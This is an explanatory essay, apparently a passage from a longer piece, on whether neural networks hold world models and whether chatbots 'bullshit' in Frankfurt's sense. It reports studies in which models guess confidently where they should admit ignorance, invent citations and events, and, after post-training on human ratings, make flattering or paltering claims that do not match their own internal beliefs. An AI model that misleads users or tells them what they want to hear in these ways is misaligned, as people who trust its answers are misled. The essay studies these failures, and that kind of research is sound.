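This conclusion is now in doubt. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and found what they call a "highly faithful internal map". They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

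The network also used this information. When the researchers changed its internal position to an intersection next to the destination, its next move was often the one that led from there to the destination. This worked in at least one ride for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test. To test for streets, they activated the representation of one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 77 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93 per cent.

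They trace the strange directions to a fault in how the network tracks the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. If the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can override it, and the network may predict a move that is legal only there. The risk is greatest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still far from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions, compared with 5.4 per cent in the rides used to draw the map. Strengthening the signal for the true position made illegal moves much less likely.

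This explains how a network with an accurate internal map could produce such an inaccurate drawing. The comparison by Vafa and colleagues ruled out random errors, but not errors caused by confusing one intersection with another under particular conditions.

The low compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair leading to the same intersection. They could read the correct intersection from the network after both routes in every pair, but 94 pairs failed the compression test. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so the test was also measuring how hard the rest of the ride was.

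The reanalysis gives good reason to stop citing the drawing as proof that the random-walk network has no map. It is a weaker defense of the network trained on shortest routes, which usually failed after a single detour and may have no comparable map. The practical problem remains even for the random-walk network, because it can have an accurate map and still give wrong directions if it tracks its position incorrectly.

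### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, the network in which other researchers had found an internal board. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for recall on distinction, compared with 0.00 and 0.27 for the version trained on championship games. Random detours at 10 per cent of moves reduced the championship version's share of fully legal games from 1.00 to 0.05, while the other version stayed at 0.97. So the best-known example of a world model in a neural network passes the coherence tests when it is trained on random games, but not when it is trained on championship games. The random-game version also learned from far more games, which may explain some of the difference.

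The 2024 study also tested large language models, using a puzzle about three people in three seats. The puzzle's state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. For example, "Ann is in seat 1" leaves two arrangements. Adding "Ben is next to Cal" changes nothing, because Ben and Cal must be in seats 2 and 3 anyway. A model that keeps track of the possible arrangements should give the same answer with or without the second clue when asked whether Ben could be in seat 3.

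GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Llama-3 70B scored 0.98 for accuracy and 0.25 for compression. These models could reason step by step before answering, so they weren't relying on a single next-token prediction.

The paper contradicts itself about the highest compression score. Its table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B, but the main text says no model scored above 40 per cent, and an appendix says none scored above 0.35. The second-highest score in the table is 0.35, so both statements may predate the Qwen result. The discrepancy doesn't affect GPT-4's score.

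Compression is a strict measure, because the researchers tried five further statements for each pair of clues and counted a single disagreement as a failure. If GPT-4's judgements of the five statements were independent, it could score 0.21 while being consistent on each one 73 per cent of the time. Even 73 per cent is poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little from the result about how current ones would do.

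### Orbits without gravity

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of the planets and sun, recorded at regular intervals, in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

To find out what it had learned, they gave it new tasks with few examples, a transfer test they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. Suppose someone sees three labelled chess positions and has to guess the rule behind the labels. A chess player might guess from the threats on the board, while someone who doesn't know the game might guess from the number of pieces. Their guesses about new positions would show what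 each pays attention to.

For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer was a weighted sum of these quantities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each task, then compared the copies' answers for new orbits. If the network generalised from the physical state, the copies would usually give similar answers for two orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for such orbits, and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

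The researchers also trained the network to predict the force of gravity on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, it returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which includes neither the distance nor the second mass. Four other samples each produced a different formula, none close to Newton's. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple predictor given the true state, they recovered Newton's law every time.

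The search has to return a formula even when the predictions follow no simple pattern, so we shouldn't read these formulas as laws that the network encodes or follows. But the failure shows that the network couldn't easily use what it had learned about orbits to learn about forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of this failure on how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were neighbours, and it learned only part of their order. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from its token representations, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. With positions represented this badly, the network can't accurately calculate distances or the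 forces that depend on them.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A network given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. When they restricted the network to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force. This fits Newton's laws, which over short intervals determine the next position from the last two.

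Liu and colleagues' experiments show that the original failure wasn't inevitable for a transformer. They also show that training on the same kind of prediction can produce either a model that fits curves or one that comes closer to representing the physical law, depending on how much of the past the network can access. However, the researchers knew which law they were looking for when they chose these restrictions. Limiting access to the past would also be hard in a language model, which often needs information from much earlier in a text.

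Vafa and colleagues tested three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the missing values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Someone who thought of gravity could have solved the problem, because multiplying each known value by the squared distance from the sun would have given roughly the same number every time. The test covered only five solar systems, but it illustrates the difference between having read about a law and noticing that it applies.

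### Using the board on a new task

The 2025 study also applied the probe to networks trained on 20 million Othello games, using random labels for the boards. The trained transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict legal moves hadn't made the network more likely to base a new task on the board.

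Part of the reason is that two different boards can allow the same moves. The trained network was more likely to confuse such boards than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, they often got it wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The networks seemed to recover as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

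This fits with the interventions on Othello-GPT. They showed that a network can use an internal board to choose legal moves, but not that it will use that board when it learns something else from 100 examples. Training on Othello did help with at least one new task, identifying which colour had more discs. A transformer already trained on Othello was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that learned the task from scratch.

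### Looking for illegal chess moves

Testing with detours measures how often a network fails under certain conditions, but searching for its mistakes is more direct. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for mistakes in 24 small networks trained on lists of chess moves. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every possible legal sequence. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time.

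In the new test, a program played White against each network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. All 24 networks made illegal moves. One network trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97 per cent of its games against this program, compared with 67 per cent against an opponent that moved at random.

A network trained on 16 million human games did better, making an illegal move in just under 40 per cent of games against the hostile program when they began with openings from its training data. When the games began with 60 random legal moves instead, the figure rose to 86 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had seemed reliable because its strong preference for good moves kept it in familiar positions.

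These results complicate the lesson about varied data, because the networks trained on random chess games were easier to defeat than those trained on human games. One possible reason is that a network trained on random games gives similar probabilities to dozens of legal moves, so a small error can rank an illegal move first. A network trained on human games usually gives a few good moves much higher probabilities. Random games may therefore teach a network more about which moves are legal but leave it less room for error when it chooses one.

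Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board a probe decodes from their chess networks has little influence on most of the networks' moves. When one kind of attack made the networks with the most training data choose an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the decoded board too, so the network hadn't used that board to rule it out. However, the probes read only the last layer, and the networks may use the board earlier, as Othello-GPT does.

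Soundness is also a very strict requirement. A person playing without seeing the board might make an illegal move in a strange position, and we wouldn't conclude that they had no idea where the pieces were. We learn more from the rate and pattern of the errors than from the fact that an opponent can find one.

### Newer and larger systems

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards and learned only from lists of moves or positions. The language models in the seating and orbital tests are larger, but they date from 2025 or earlier. These results leave open whether newer systems have the same problem.

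The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, released by ARC Prize, provides some evidence. Its simple games on a coloured grid come without instructions or a stated goal, so the player has to work out what the objects are, what each action does and how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37 per cent.

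Scores then rose quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's newest model. The model used the standard harness, the software that connects it to the games and lets it keep notes as it plays.

These percentages are calculated by dividing the number of actions a capable human beginner needs by the number the model takes, then squaring the result, so they aren't the share of games won. A model that takes 100 actions to finish a level that a person finishes in 10 gets 1 per cent for it. The models may therefore have made progress in some games despite their low scores in March, but a model must play efficiently to score above 60 per cent.

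Success at these games is much better evidence of a world model than producing a legal taxi route. The taxi network could rely on patterns from millions of rides through the same streets, whereas a player has to discover the rules and use them to plan. It is hard to see how a system could do this efficiently without some working model of the game. The result also counts against the view that a system trained to predict text can only repeat what usually comes next, although post-training probably contributed a lot.

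But the taxi network also looked excellent until conditions changed, and the benchmark can only partly reveal the same weakness in newer systems. This is because it tests whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, but not whether the model treats two routes to the same position alike or copes when forced into a position it would never have chosen.

Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, is the closest thing to a detour test for a 2026 frontier model. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, which would have been possible because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's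 format became public. The same question applies to GPT-6 Astra, which came out later still. However, one game on one private benchmark is weak evidence, and it can't show whether either company trained on similar games.

Another difficulty is that the score depends on the software running the model as well as the model itself. With the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it reached 38.3 per cent when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old information instead of losing it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The model's weights hadn't changed, so it had failed earlier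 partly because it couldn't remember what it had already worked out.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a computer program. The system checks the program against what has happened so far, corrects it when a prediction fails, and uses it to plan. They report scoring 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models, but ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. They replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score.

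If the score holds up, a language model can build a very good world model even if its own activations don't contain one. The program is an explicit set of states and rules, much like Craik's small-scale model. Coherence is easier to achieve this way, because a program that stores the current position will treat two routes to it alike. Mistakes are also easier to find, because anyone can read the program. But someone has to set up this process, and a chatbot answering an ordinary question may not write such a program.

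Writing a program is also much harder when the world isn't a game with fixed rules. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could keep a simulated world running by updating its state as events happened and carrying their consequences forward. The models' scores fell steadily as the researchers removed the structure they had built into the world. All eight did worst at checking which events caused which. A model can get each event right and still lose track of how the events are connected, much as the taxi network could give 60 legal moves in a row and then lose its place.

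## The comparison with human bullshitting

The taxi networks kept giving directions after they had lost track of the taxi, and chatbots sometimes answer questions with nothing to base an answer on. Many writers have compared this to people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt analysed this kind of talk under its everyday name, bullshit.

A human bullshitter usually has a good model of the world and neglects it. A language model could not do this if it had no world model, so the comparison is hard to reconcile with the claim, often made alongside it, that language models have none.

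### Frankfurt's bullshitter and Cohen's nonsense

Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, published as an essay in 1986 and as a short book in 2005, compares the bullshitter with the liar. Both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The liar is hiding an attempt to lead the listener away from it. Someone who lies to the police about where a friend was on Tuesday, for example, has to keep the friend's real whereabouts in mind to avoid giving them away. The bullshitter is hiding that he doesn't care whether what he says is true, and in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt describes his motive as "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are".

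Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives a standard summary of Frankfurt's view:

- Bullshitters are indifferent to whether what they say is true.
- They are indifferent to what their audience believes about it.
- They intend to deceive the audience into thinking that they aren't bullshitting.
- Bullshitting is incompatible with lying.

Fisher's example is a politician who tells a crowd that their town is wonderful because of its people. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and doesn't mind if nobody is convinced, as long as the remark seems sincere. The remark could be true. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lies, because a liar at least pays attention to the truth.

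Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to all four conditions, and one of Frankfurt's own examples is hard to reconcile with the third. When Fania Pascal was ill, she told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She almost certainly was not trying to deceive him about how much she knew about how such a dog feels.

G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), located bullshit in the text instead of the speaker's state of mind, so even a sincere author who cares about the truth can write it. His main target was academic writing so obscure that nobody could make it clear without turning it into something else. One sign of this is that adding or removing "not" leaves a sentence just as plausible. For example, "Meaning is the silence of structure" sounds no better or worse than "Meaning is not the silence of structure".

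Cohen's account applies to a chatbot whether or not it has intentions. But the account doesn't cover the errors that bother most critics, because an invented reference with an author, a journal and page numbers is clear but false. Frankfurt agreed that the nonsense Cohen described was also bullshit, but he thought indifference to truth was much more dangerous.

### The argument that ChatGPT bullshits

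The best-known use of Frankfurt's idea is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. Their main argument has five steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether its output is true.
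4. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, which aims at likely and convincing text instead of accurate text, so it is still indifferent.
5. Either way, ChatGPT produces bullshit.

They call this soft bullshit, which doesn't require any intention to mislead. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. Frankfurt mostly describes only a lack of concern for the truth, but in places he makes this intention essential to bullshit. Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, because its function is to imitate a person, and a function might count as an intention. They admit that this depends on controversial views about the mind. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries adds that if the wildest speculation were correct and these systems really had intentions, that would in some ways be worse,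 because they would intend to deceive us.

The third step seems to make a rock a bullshitter, since a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either. Hicks and colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like someone's claims about the world. This reply excludes rocks, but it doesn't explain why lacking an attitude to truth should count as indifference to it.

The fourth step has a different problem. Hicks and colleagues infer what the system does from the task of predicting text. They accept that this task favours true sentences to some extent, since people are right more often than chance, but answer that good bullshit often contains some truth, which helps make it convincing. This reply is reasonable for a base model but weaker for systems whose post-training also rewards correct answers.

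Their other argument is about the word "hallucination", the usual name for a chatbot's false statements. A person who hallucinates misperceives something, but a language model without sensors perceives nothing and produces true and false sentences by the same process. They also worry that the word suggests connecting the model to better sources of information, which they consider a poor remedy. Scientific American published a popular version of the argument, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*.

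The objection to the term "hallucination" is fair, but the pessimism about connecting models to outside sources was based on early attempts, such as linking GPT-4 to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha in 2023. Results were mixed even then, as models connected to databases did much better on some tests. Chatbots now routinely search the web or run calculations before they answer.

### Replies from other philosophers

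The opinion article *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* denies that the idea of indifference applies to a machine, and compares calling a language model indifferent to truth to calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. The article then accuses other AI systems of "synthetic epistemic fraud, even in the absence of intention". If a system can commit fraud without intentions, it is hard to see why it couldn't bullshit without them.

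Fisher makes a more careful objection. Even if indifference is only the absence of an attitude, a bullshitter still has to say something, which on the usual philosophical account requires the right kind of intention. When the wind in the trees makes a sound like "shhh", it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher still sees a real similarity between chatbots and bullshitters, so she offers a definition that avoids mental states. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a request for facts with a statement without first assessing whether the statement is true.

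Under this definition, a chatbot can stop bullshitting. Its software could hold back a draft answer, compare it with published sources and remove or flag anything doubtful. It could also recognise a factual question and pass it to a search engine or calculator. Even if the sources were bad and the answer false, the chatbot wouldn't be bullshitting, just as a person who sincerely repeats a bad newspaper's mistake isn't. Fisher notes that a system which checked its answers and released only the false ones would be more like a liar.

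Fisher's definition makes the charge testable, and it explains why the same model might bullshit in one product but not in another. It is less clear about what counts as assessing a statement. A chatbot might run a search and then write something the results don't support. A model without search might have internal activations that distinguish true statements from false ones and affect its answer. Fisher treats prediction alone as involving no assessment, but whether she is right depends on what the network computes.

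A second group of critics returns to Cohen's idea and judges the output. Wyatt's *Output first* builds on a 2025 paper by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, who argue that Hicks and colleagues' account has three faults. It doesn't easily explain why systems trained to be correct still produce bullshit, since such systems seem to track the truth to some extent. It compares the model to a person who could care about truth but doesn't. And it counts everything a language model produces as bullshit, including the useful parts.

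Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft philosophy paper and identifies serious flaws that its author had missed. Hicks and colleagues have to call both responses bullshit, while most people would use the word only for the list.

Wyatt separates them by adapting an account by the philosopher Florian Cova. Cova imagines a visitor to a pretentious French restaurant who orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and receives sardines in oil. The name isn't random, and an experienced diner might work out what it refers to, so whoever wrote the menu wasn't indifferent to the facts. Cova calls the name bullshit because it seems much more interesting than it turns out to be. In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an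 inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

This fits the two cases but makes the category too wide. A careful historian who gives the wrong date because an archive mislabelled a letter may not further anyone's inquiry, but few people would call the mistake bullshit. Someone who invents a date and happens to be right would not count as a bullshitter by this standard. Frankfurt's account distinguishes these speakers by how they arrived at their statements. Chatbot users need the same distinction because they want to know how far to trust the next answer, as well as whether the last one was useful.

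Two other replies concern whether the label is useful. *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (Tigard, 2025) asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program, and holds that doing so properly requires understanding both how the models work and what bullshit is. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) argues that the charge has implausible implications and is counterproductive in education, where it undermines efforts to reduce harm and obscures possible benefits. Both arguments are about the effects of using the label, which could be unhelpful in a classroom and still be accurate.

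Hicks and colleagues most need to answer the reply about attitudes. For Humphries, language models are by definition at least soft bullshitters, because they cannot care about the truth. Slater gives a more practical reason in *Truth, Verification and LLMs*, that a language model "is not verifying things with the real world". This reason is close to Fisher's test, and it no longer applies when a chatbot checks its answer against an outside source.

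### What a bullshitter has to know

*On Chat AI and BS*, a column in the trade magazine KMWorld, points out the weakness of the comparison, which is that you have to be able to regard the truth to disregard it. The column concludes that a language model can't do this because it has only a map of how people put words together.

Human bullshitting also takes more knowledge than it might seem. A student who hasn't done the reading has to avoid saying anything the teacher will recognise as absurd. That requires at least a rough model of the subject, and a model of what the teacher knows and wants to hear. The student relies heavily on the second model but doesn't use the first to ask whether an answer is correct. The student can stop bullshitting if the teacher asks them to be honest about whether they did the reading.

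We can compare four speakers by asking each of them who wrote *The Lamplighter of Kessel Street*, a nonexistent book whose title we made up.

A liar who knows this might answer "Edith Marlow, in 1887" to send the questioner on a pointless search. A bullshitter at a party has no idea whether the book exists but wants to seem well read, so he calls it an underrated portrait of Victorian London. An honest guesser says, "I don't know it, but it sounds like a Victorian children's book." The fourth case is a pure text predictor, a base model with no post-training or search tool, which continues the words "*The Lamplighter of Kessel Street* is a novel by".

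In ordinary writing, a person's name nearly always follows such a phrase, because people seldom use one about a book that doesn't exist. The model therefore gives most of its probability to names, though it might spread that probability over thousands of them, with no first name above 3 per cent. The program draws one anyway, and the name becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the name is Edith, the next sentence will probably say "she", and if a user asks for the publisher, the model will probably name one.

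| Speaker | What the answer depends on | Effect of learning that the book exists | What the speaker hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | The truth, in order to avoid it | The lie changes | The wish to mislead about the book |
| Bullshitter | The impression it will make | Little or none | Indifference to whether the answer is true |
| Honest guesser | Limited evidence, such as the title | The guess improves | Nothing |
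| Text predictor | What usually follows such words | New probabilities, if the information is in the prompt | Nothing, as far as we know |

The text predictor resembles the bullshitter in giving a fluent answer that no fact about the book supports. But it isn't trying to make an impression, and it gives a precise name where a sensible bullshitter would stay vague to avoid being caught. It also resembles the honest guesser, because its answer depends on the evidence in the title. But the guesser says "I don't know it", while the model's uncertainty is in the probabilities, which the reader doesn't see.

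Chatbots aren't pure text predictors, and they don't all respond to a false question in the same way. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond, though she knew of no such incident. ChatGPT placed it at a garden party in the summer of 1992 and added that Major came out soaked but smiling. In November, it answered the same request by saying that there was no record of the event and that she might be misremembering. Fisher notes that other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts. Still, a human bullshitter's habits wouldn't change this much in a month because of an engineer's decision.

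### Looking for indifference inside the model

Experiments can partly answer whether a language model is indifferent to truth. Researchers can test whether anything inside the model distinguishes true statements from false ones, and whether that distinction affects what the model says. If the model has no internal distinction between true and false to disregard, the comparison with a bullshitter fails. The comparison is much closer if the distinction exists but has no effect on the output.

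Probes provide some evidence on the first point. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used no labels. They gave the model each statement and its negation, and looked for a function of the activations that gave the two opposite values. If a probe gives "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Oslo is not in Norway" a probability of about 0.1.

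Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such probes, when trained on plain statements, did badly once "not" was added to the statements. One possible reason is that a probe can succeed on plain statements by detecting that "Oslo" and "Norway" go together, and those words also go together in the negated sentence. The method without labels can't separate what is true from what most people would say, because both change when a sentence is negated.

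Levinstein and Herrmann thought the existing probes had not settled whether language models have beliefs. They didn't rule beliefs out, since representing what is true could help a system predict text.

Later work explained some of the failures. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that truth affects a model's activations in two separate directions. One direction distinguishes true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other also distinguishes them, but it reverses when the statements contain "not". A probe trained only on plain statements mixes the two directions and so misclassifies negated statements. A probe that separated them classified about 94 per cent of simple statements correctly. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark showed that changing a model's activations along a direction found by a probe could make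 the model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false.

These results come from short, uncontroversial sentences, and a probe trained on them could be detecting what people generally accept as true. But the results make it hard to argue that nothing inside a language model corresponds to the difference between truth and falsehood.

Researchers can also study this question without looking inside a model, by measuring its calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right about 70 per cent of the time. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked Anthropic's models to answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. The larger models were fairly well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted, but had more trouble with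 unfamiliar kinds of question.

In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, before and after post-training. The average gap was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The base model's probabilities almost exactly matched how often it was correct, and post-training made them less accurate.

Good calibration in a base model isn't surprising, because the training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match what comes next. On exam questions, what comes next is usually the correct answer. Good calibration means that the model has some information about its own reliability, though it doesn't show that the model cares about truth. A bullshitter who says everything with the same assurance doesn't give the listener that information, and neither does a chatbot that shows one answer without the probabilities.

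### Rewards for guessing and for pleasing people

To understand why a chatbot gives an answer when the probabilities are so uncertain, we have to look at its training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) begins with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so it depends on having seen the date often enough. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to be wrong about at least a fifth of them. Such errors would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true.

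Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. In OpenAI's summary, which Wyatt quotes, standard training and evaluation procedures "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty".

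They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for errors. If the threshold is 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points. The guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right now has an expected score of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent.

A test that counts only correct answers can hide large differences in how often models make errors. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined 52 per cent. Ranking them by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

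On this account, the model resembles an exam candidate more than a bullshitter. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice paper isn't deceiving anyone, because the examiner knows that students guess. Any deception comes from putting a system with the same habit into a conversation where the user expects people to say when they are guessing. Wyatt reaches a similar conclusion with an imaginary model trained only on medical articles. Asked when Sally Hemings was born, the model will tend to produce bullshit if its developers have also trained it to answer every question, but not if they have trained it to answer only when it has the information.

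*Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) comes closest to measuring Frankfurt's idea directly. Its bullshit index compares a model's explicit claims, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, with its "beliefs", estimated as the probability it gives to each statement when asked in a different format. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two.

Suppose an assistant answers shoppers who ask whether four kettles are safe to leave on overnight. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the first two being safe and 0.1 to each of the others. If it recommends the first two and warns against the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, r is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on the truth as closely as an honest speaker's do. If it recommends the first and third and warns against the others, r is 0 and the index is 1. The index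 therefore separates the bullshitter from both the liar and the honest speaker, as Frankfurt did.

Liang and colleagues found that post-training on human ratings raised the index considerably. In tests where an assistant helped people choose products, it became more likely to make positive claims whether or not it had evidence for them. Its beliefs, measured separately, changed much less than its claims, which suggests that the training had weakened the connection between them and not just confused the model about the facts. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering also increased some kinds of bullshit, especially empty rhetoric and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

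The index is limited because the "belief" it uses is itself an output of the model, so post-training may affect how the model reports it. Paltering also fits Frankfurt's description badly, because someone who selects true statements to mislead is paying close attention to the truth. The experiments with human ratings used models that are small by current standards, and companies have changed their training since.

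Still, this is the best evidence for the comparison, and it supports a different version from the one critics usually give. In these experiments, the model had some information about what was true, and training it to please people made its claims depend less on that information. The model was therefore much closer to Frankfurt's politician than to a system with no model of the world. Its indifference to the truth was also a matter of degree that developers can increase or reduce, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models bullshit by definition.

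### Whether people talk this way too

Some writers suggest that people often produce speech much as language models do. In *Better Babblers* (2017), published before the first GPT model, the economist Robin Hanson argued that much human talk relies on simple associations between words, which he called babbling. After many years of marking student essays, he thought that the typical student had learned which words go together and which combinations sound good. Most students got an exam question wrong when the correct answer differed from the one these associations suggested. He thought polite conversation and many inspirational talks needed little more than these associations.

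Sarah Constantin developed the idea in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), after reading samples from GPT-2. When she skimmed them, they seemed like ordinary articles, and she noticed the contradictions only when she read carefully. If she couldn't follow a paragraph while skimming, it felt the same whether the cause was her inattention or the text making no sense. She concluded that such a program could already pass for a person if readers weren't concentrating. Her evidence is mostly about why people accept nonsense when they read, which is a separate question from why they produce it, but she also suspected that people write and speak just as inattentively.

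Like the transfer test for a world model, Hanson's exam question asks for an answer that depends on the underlying structure and can't be guessed from familiar wording. But he reports his impressions as a teacher, not the results of a study. Similarly, Crooked Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023) remarks only in passing that people seldom admit ignorance in conversation, which would make ChatGPT's bullshitting "all-too-human".

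Surveys provide firmer evidence that people answer questions about things that don't exist. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. There was no such law, but about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had thought about the matter. The respondents were in much the same position as the text predictor with the invented novel, and inviting them to say "don't know" had a similar effect to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.

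Psychologists have also shown that people can fail to use what they know. In a 1981 study by Erickson and Mattson, most people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answered "two", including people who knew that the story is about Noah. The question has the right general associations, and they answered it without checking every word. This is good evidence for Constantin's view that inattentive people respond to the rough pattern of a sentence.

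*The BS-Meter* (2024) compares the language itself, using a statistical model trained with ChatGPT's output. The model finds features similar to ChatGPT's in the political language that George Orwell criticised and in the language of what the anthropologist David Graeber called bullshit jobs. The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence about how people produce such language. ChatGPT learned from human writing, including plenty of political and corporate prose, so we would expect the style to match even if the processes had nothing in common.

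People can babble even though they have a world model, and they can usually stop. Someone who babbles about quantum mechanics can still find the way home, notice that the shop is shut and change plans. The people who say "two" know about Noah, and most of them see the mistake once someone points it out. None of the evidence above shows that people only babble, and neither Hanson nor Constantin claims that they do.

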